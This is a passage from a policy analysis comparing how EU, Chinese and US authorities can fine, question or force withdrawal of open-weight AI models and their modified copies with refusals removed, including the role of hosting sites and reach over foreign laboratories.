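maximum fine = the larger of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

The two limits, 3% of turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. A laboratory with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, though a fine that large is unlikely because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. The fixed limit is still hardest on developers that give their models away and earn little, whereas California's revenue test favours them.

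*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the EU's enforcement procedure. The AI Office can ask for a model's weights, its source code and as much access as the provider's own employees have. With an open-weight model, it could download the weights, remove the refusals and test the result without asking the developer. It would need its formal powers only for what the developer had not released, such as the training code.

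The same regulation contains the closest thing in EU law to a power to stop an upload. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. An infringement may be hard to find before the upload, because the Act ties most duties to placing a model on the market and excludes models still in research or development, as 张 (2026) points out in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*. The clearest infringement at that stage would be failing to notify the Commission that the model had reached 10^25 FLOP. If the developer had notified on time, the Commission might have little to accuse it of until the weights were public. The developer could also challenge the power itself, because Article 93 does not mention interim measures.

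Ordinary cases will be slow. A provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. That period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting information, normally up to a limit of ten years. If the infringement continues, the five years begin only when it stops, and a developer that leaves a non-compliant model on its download page is probably still infringing.

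These powers apply only to providers, so they don't cover most modifiers, who stay far below the one-third threshold. If a modifier builds a product on the modified copy, national authorities enforce most of the rules for that product. Many governments have been slow to prepare for this. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their point of contact would be.

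According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This group includes DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI published on 5 August 2025. A company that retrained Llama 3.1 heavily enough in 2026 to become a provider would presumably not qualify for the later date either, because its own model would be new.

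### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties to evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents and keep models secure.

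Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models:

- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outsiders
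- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

Two of the four safety questions, on theft of the weights and monitoring, make little sense for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and the developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers. Nothing in Virkkunen's account suggests that the Commission asked what a model can do once someone has removed its refusals, which is the most useful question to ask an open-weight developer.

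In November the Commission followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been recently, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. No fine or withdrawal had become public by late November. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which several organisations and two members of the European Parliament called for the full range of measures, including fines and removal from the market. They argue that the AI Office must be able to check what providers declare about their own models, such as how much compute they used. This matters for open weights because a developer that understates its training compute could stay below 10^25 FLOP on paper and avoid the heaviest duties.

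The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission is hiring. Even 160 people could not keep track of modified copies, because in early 2026 modifiers were publishing about 338 new models without safeguards a month, more than nine for each of the 36 staff.

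### Withdrawing weights that people have copied

The AI Act's definitions of recall and withdrawal refer to AI systems, and they fit ordinary products better than files. A recall aims to get a system back from deployers or disable it. A withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A developer can do neither to a copy on somebody else's disk. But both definitions describe what a measure aims to achieve, so the developer could probably comply by taking the steps that are still possible, such as deleting its download page, closing its hosted version to Europeans and asking hosting sites to remove other copies.

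Volunteers could put the model back online, since the Commission's request to the developer wouldn't bind them. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity, so someone who re-uploads the weights for free is probably not making them available on the market in that sense. The MIT licence would also permit the re-upload, if the developer used it.

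In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew them about a day later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already copied the weights uploaded them to Hugging Face again.

An official withdrawal would still affect businesses, though criminals would have no reason to stop using the model. Cloud companies would probably stop offering it, and a bank that had built a product on it would have to consider replacing the model.

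### How the CAC enforces its rules

In China, most enforcement takes place before launch, when officials can withhold the filing number that a company needs. A running service must prominently display the model's name and its filing or launch number, which makes an unfiled service easy to spot. The Cyberspace Administration of China repeated this requirement in November.

If a service breaks the rules, Chinese officials often begin by summoning its managers to a meeting and telling them what to correct. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, they can also issue warnings, criticise the company publicly, order corrections and suspend the service. The measures set no fines of their own but refer to other laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious failures to stop illegal content.

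App stores can remove many services at once. In August 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 apps offering services like ChatGPT from its Chinese store.

The CAC also runs campaigns lasting several months, in which its offices across the country look for the same kinds of violation. It announced the current one at the end of April 2026, with checks on model registration, safety review and training data, according to the government website gov.cn. The first phase also targeted weak safety filters, as 经济日报's *清理违法违规信息600余万条 中央网信办出手整治AI应用乱象* (2026) reported. The table compares the results reported in 崔's *1.4万余款AI产品、2.6万余个账号被处置！网信办出手了* (2026) with those of a similar 2025 campaign, reported in MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*.

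| First phase of campaign | AI products dealt with | Items of content removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 |
| 2026 | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |

The 2026 figure for products is more than six times the number of services and applications that had completed filing or registration by the end of October, so most of these products must have been small websites, apps and agents. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* also links the first phase to several large developers of open-weight models, including Alibaba, Zhipu (Z.ai), Xiyu (the company behind MiniMax) and DeepSeek.

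In September, the CAC reported that it had told the operators of Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, four of China's main chatbots, to check their own services and improve how they block content that could harm minors. According to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), officials had removed 5.61 million items since the campaign began. That is fewer than the total for the first phase alone, so the two figures must count different things.

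The campaign totals do not separate unfiled services from other violations, or modified open-weight models from other products. Individual cases suggest that penalties are often light. In 2024, a district office in Chongqing gave a warning to a company whose AI writing site had generated prohibited content, and suspended the writing function for 15 days. *企业AI备案了吗？*, by the lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026), describes an inspection of a company that had built an application on a filed model and thought the developer's filing was enough. Officials told the company to complete its own procedure. The two lawyers do not name the company or mention a fine.

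A company that ran a modified copy on its own servers and offered it to the public would have a weaker excuse, because it could not point to anyone's filing. 朱 and 吕 note that no published rule specifies how much fine-tuning requires a new filing, which leaves local officials some discretion. The prison sentences in the Alien Chat case were far harsher than these administrative penalties, but they were for obscenity.

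### American penalties and promises

California's SB 53 has the clearest American penalties for developers of advanced models. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, on a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

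SB 53's penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so a well-funded start-up with low revenue could ignore its lighter duties under the law without risking an SB 53 civil penalty. The attorney general might instead use California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice. That law is also the most likely way to enforce AB 2013, the training-data law that can apply to small modifiers, because AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own.

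SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large company. In the EU, a developer with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million, 300 times that amount. New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As with SB 53, the state's attorney general will enforce it.

California's attorney general does not appear to have brought an SB 53 case over an open-weight model. The closest American action came from San Francisco's city attorney, who sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024 under the Unfair Competition Law. According to the complaint, the sites' technology came partly from open-source image models that others had adapted to produce pornography. The city did not sue the developers of the original models or the people who had modified them. By mid-2025, ten of the sites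 were offline or inaccessible in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. State suits over hosted chatbots are also a poor guide to enforcement over open-weight models, because companies that host chatbots still control their products.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could use this power against a developer that advertised its model's refusals as permanent while knowing that anyone could remove them. For a first violation, the FTC usually seeks an order to stop the practice, and it can ask for fines if the company breaks that order.

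The FTC is less likely to pursue a company merely for supplying a tool that others misuse. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving its customers the means to produce fake reviews, and Rytr accepted an order to stop offering its review-writing feature. The FTC cancelled the order in December 2025, under new leadership. If the agency cancelled an order over a hosted tool with an obvious deceptive use, it seems unlikely to act against someone who gives away a general-purpose model whose refusals have been removed.

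CAISI cannot penalise anyone, and developers can decline both its testing agreements and the voluntary cyber review. It can publish alarming test results for an open-weight model, but it cannot order the developer or a hosting site to act on them. However, a voluntary promise can become enforceable if a company uses it in marketing. For example, the FTC could bring a deception claim against a developer that told customers it had every model independently tested before release but then skipped the tests.

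### Hosting sites

The law requires little of hosting sites as long as what they host is legal. They still look like a good place to enforce the rules, because a handful of them distribute most models and the companies behind them are easy to find.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a hosting site from liability for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. The site has to offer a way to report such material and must give uploaders its reasons when it removes something. Authorities can order it to act against specific illegal content but can't require it to monitor everything. The maximum fine is 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's limit for model providers. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X under this law over sexually explicit images made with its generative AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU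 begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

These rules could help remove an image system that falls under the EU's new prohibition. They do little about an ordinary language model whose refusals have been removed, because publishing one is usually lawful and anyone reporting it to the site would usually have nothing illegal to point to.

American law protects sites more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from most claims over what users post, with exceptions that include federal crimes and intellectual property. It covers "information" that users provide, a term that is probably broad enough to include model weights, although courts have not settled the point. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but this requirement does not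 extend to any model that made them.

Copyright may be the quickest legal way to get a modified model taken down in the United States. A developer whose licence prohibits removing safeguards could send a copyright notice to the site hosting the copy. If the notice is proper, the site has a strong reason to comply, because removing the material promptly can protect it from liability. The uploader could object that nobody owns copyright in weights, and the site could then restore the file unless the developer sued.

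Chinese hosting sites must stop distributing illegal content when they find it, keep records and report it to the authorities. The authorities can block access to foreign sites. Hugging Face has been unreachable from mainland China by ordinary means since 2023, but a volunteer-run mirror lets Chinese developers download the site's models.

In practice, what happens to most modified copies depends on the hosting site's own rules. These rules leave sites considerable discretion. In October, for example, Hugging Face removed one modified copy of GLM-5.3 but left other models by the same maker online.

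Sites also struggle to find copies of a model they have removed. A site can calculate a file's hash, a short code derived from its contents, and block later uploads with the same hash. But if someone compresses the model or alters a single weight, the hash changes. The site could instead look for uploads that name the deleted model as their source, but this works only if uploaders are honest. Comparing the weights would catch more copies but take more computing power. Even if one site did all this well, people could still share the file on other sites or directly between computers.

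### Which targets each regime can reach

The table shows how these powers apply to a modifier known only by a username, a laboratory abroad, and a domestic company that sells access to a modified copy.

| Target | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous modifier | Rarely, though sites must remove illegal copies | Easier to identify on a Chinese site, but often has no duty to enforce | Rarely, and usually only if a crime is involved |
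| Foreign laboratory | Through a representative, local assets or customers | Can block its services but not its releases abroad | Through American business or assets |
| Domestic company running a modified copy | Yes, mostly through national authorities | Yes, and can suspend the service | Yes, but has few duties to enforce |

#### The anonymous modifier

EU authorities can order a hosting site to hand over the information it holds about a user, and American prosecutors can subpoena it. If the site collected only an email address, that may not be enough to identify the user. Chinese platforms must check users' real identities, usually through a phone number, so the CAC could more easily trace someone who uploaded a model to a Chinese site.

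Identifying the person who removed a model's safeguards is often pointless, because publishing a general-purpose language model that does not refuse requests is usually lawful. The police would have a reason to pursue someone who designed the model for hacking or knowingly helped a criminal, but copies of the model would stay in circulation even after a conviction.

#### The foreign laboratory

To enforce the AI Act against foreign developers, the EU relies mainly on the authorised representative that Article 54 requires them to appoint. The AI Office can contact the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office. However, Article 101 allows the AI Office to seek fines only against the provider.

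A laboratory that qualifies for the open-source exemption doesn't need a representative. The AI Office can still send it questions, because the Office's powers apply wherever a provider has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If the laboratory doesn't reply, the Commission can fine it, but a Chinese court is unlikely to collect the fine, so the Commission would need to find assets in the EU. Alibaba has data centres in Germany, but a laboratory that only uploads weights may own nothing in Europe.

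A dispute between Italy and DeepSeek in January 2025 shows what a regulator can and cannot do when a company does not cooperate. After Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The day after the app disappeared, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights.

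Customers may give the EU more influence over Chinese laboratories. 张 (2026) reports in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. A company like Siemens needs suppliers that comply with EU law, so a Chinese laboratory that wants its business has a reason to answer the AI Office. The incentive is weaker for a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe.

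California would first have to show that its courts have jurisdiction, which requires a connection between the defendant's conduct and the state. Selling access to Californians would normally provide one, but it is less clear whether offering a free download would. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court allowed a Californian to sue a Canadian company in California for collecting data from his phone, even though the company did not single out Californians. The attorney general could argue that a laboratory offering weights to everyone is also offering them to Californians. The laboratory could reply that it took nothing from anyone's device and that the hosting site delivered the file. Even if California won, it could collect the penalty only from assets the laboratory held in the United States.

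China has the simplest approach to foreign laboratories. Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break its rules. The CAC can't penalise Meta for publishing weights in California, but any company that builds a public chatbot on those weights in China must itself go through the CAC.

#### The domestic company

Authorities in all three regimes can reach a domestic company because it has an address, staff and a bank account, but their powers over it differ greatly. Officials in Shanghai could suspend an uncensored chatbot as soon as they found that it had no filing. Authorities in Paris could check whether the company tells users that they are talking to a machine, but they could not normally object to a text chatbot just because it does not refuse requests.

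In Los Angeles, the attorney general would have to show that the company had misled its customers, knowingly helped someone break the law or violated a rule for a particular kind of service, such as companion chatbots. A company that openly advertises its model as uncensored has not misled its customers about the missing refusals.
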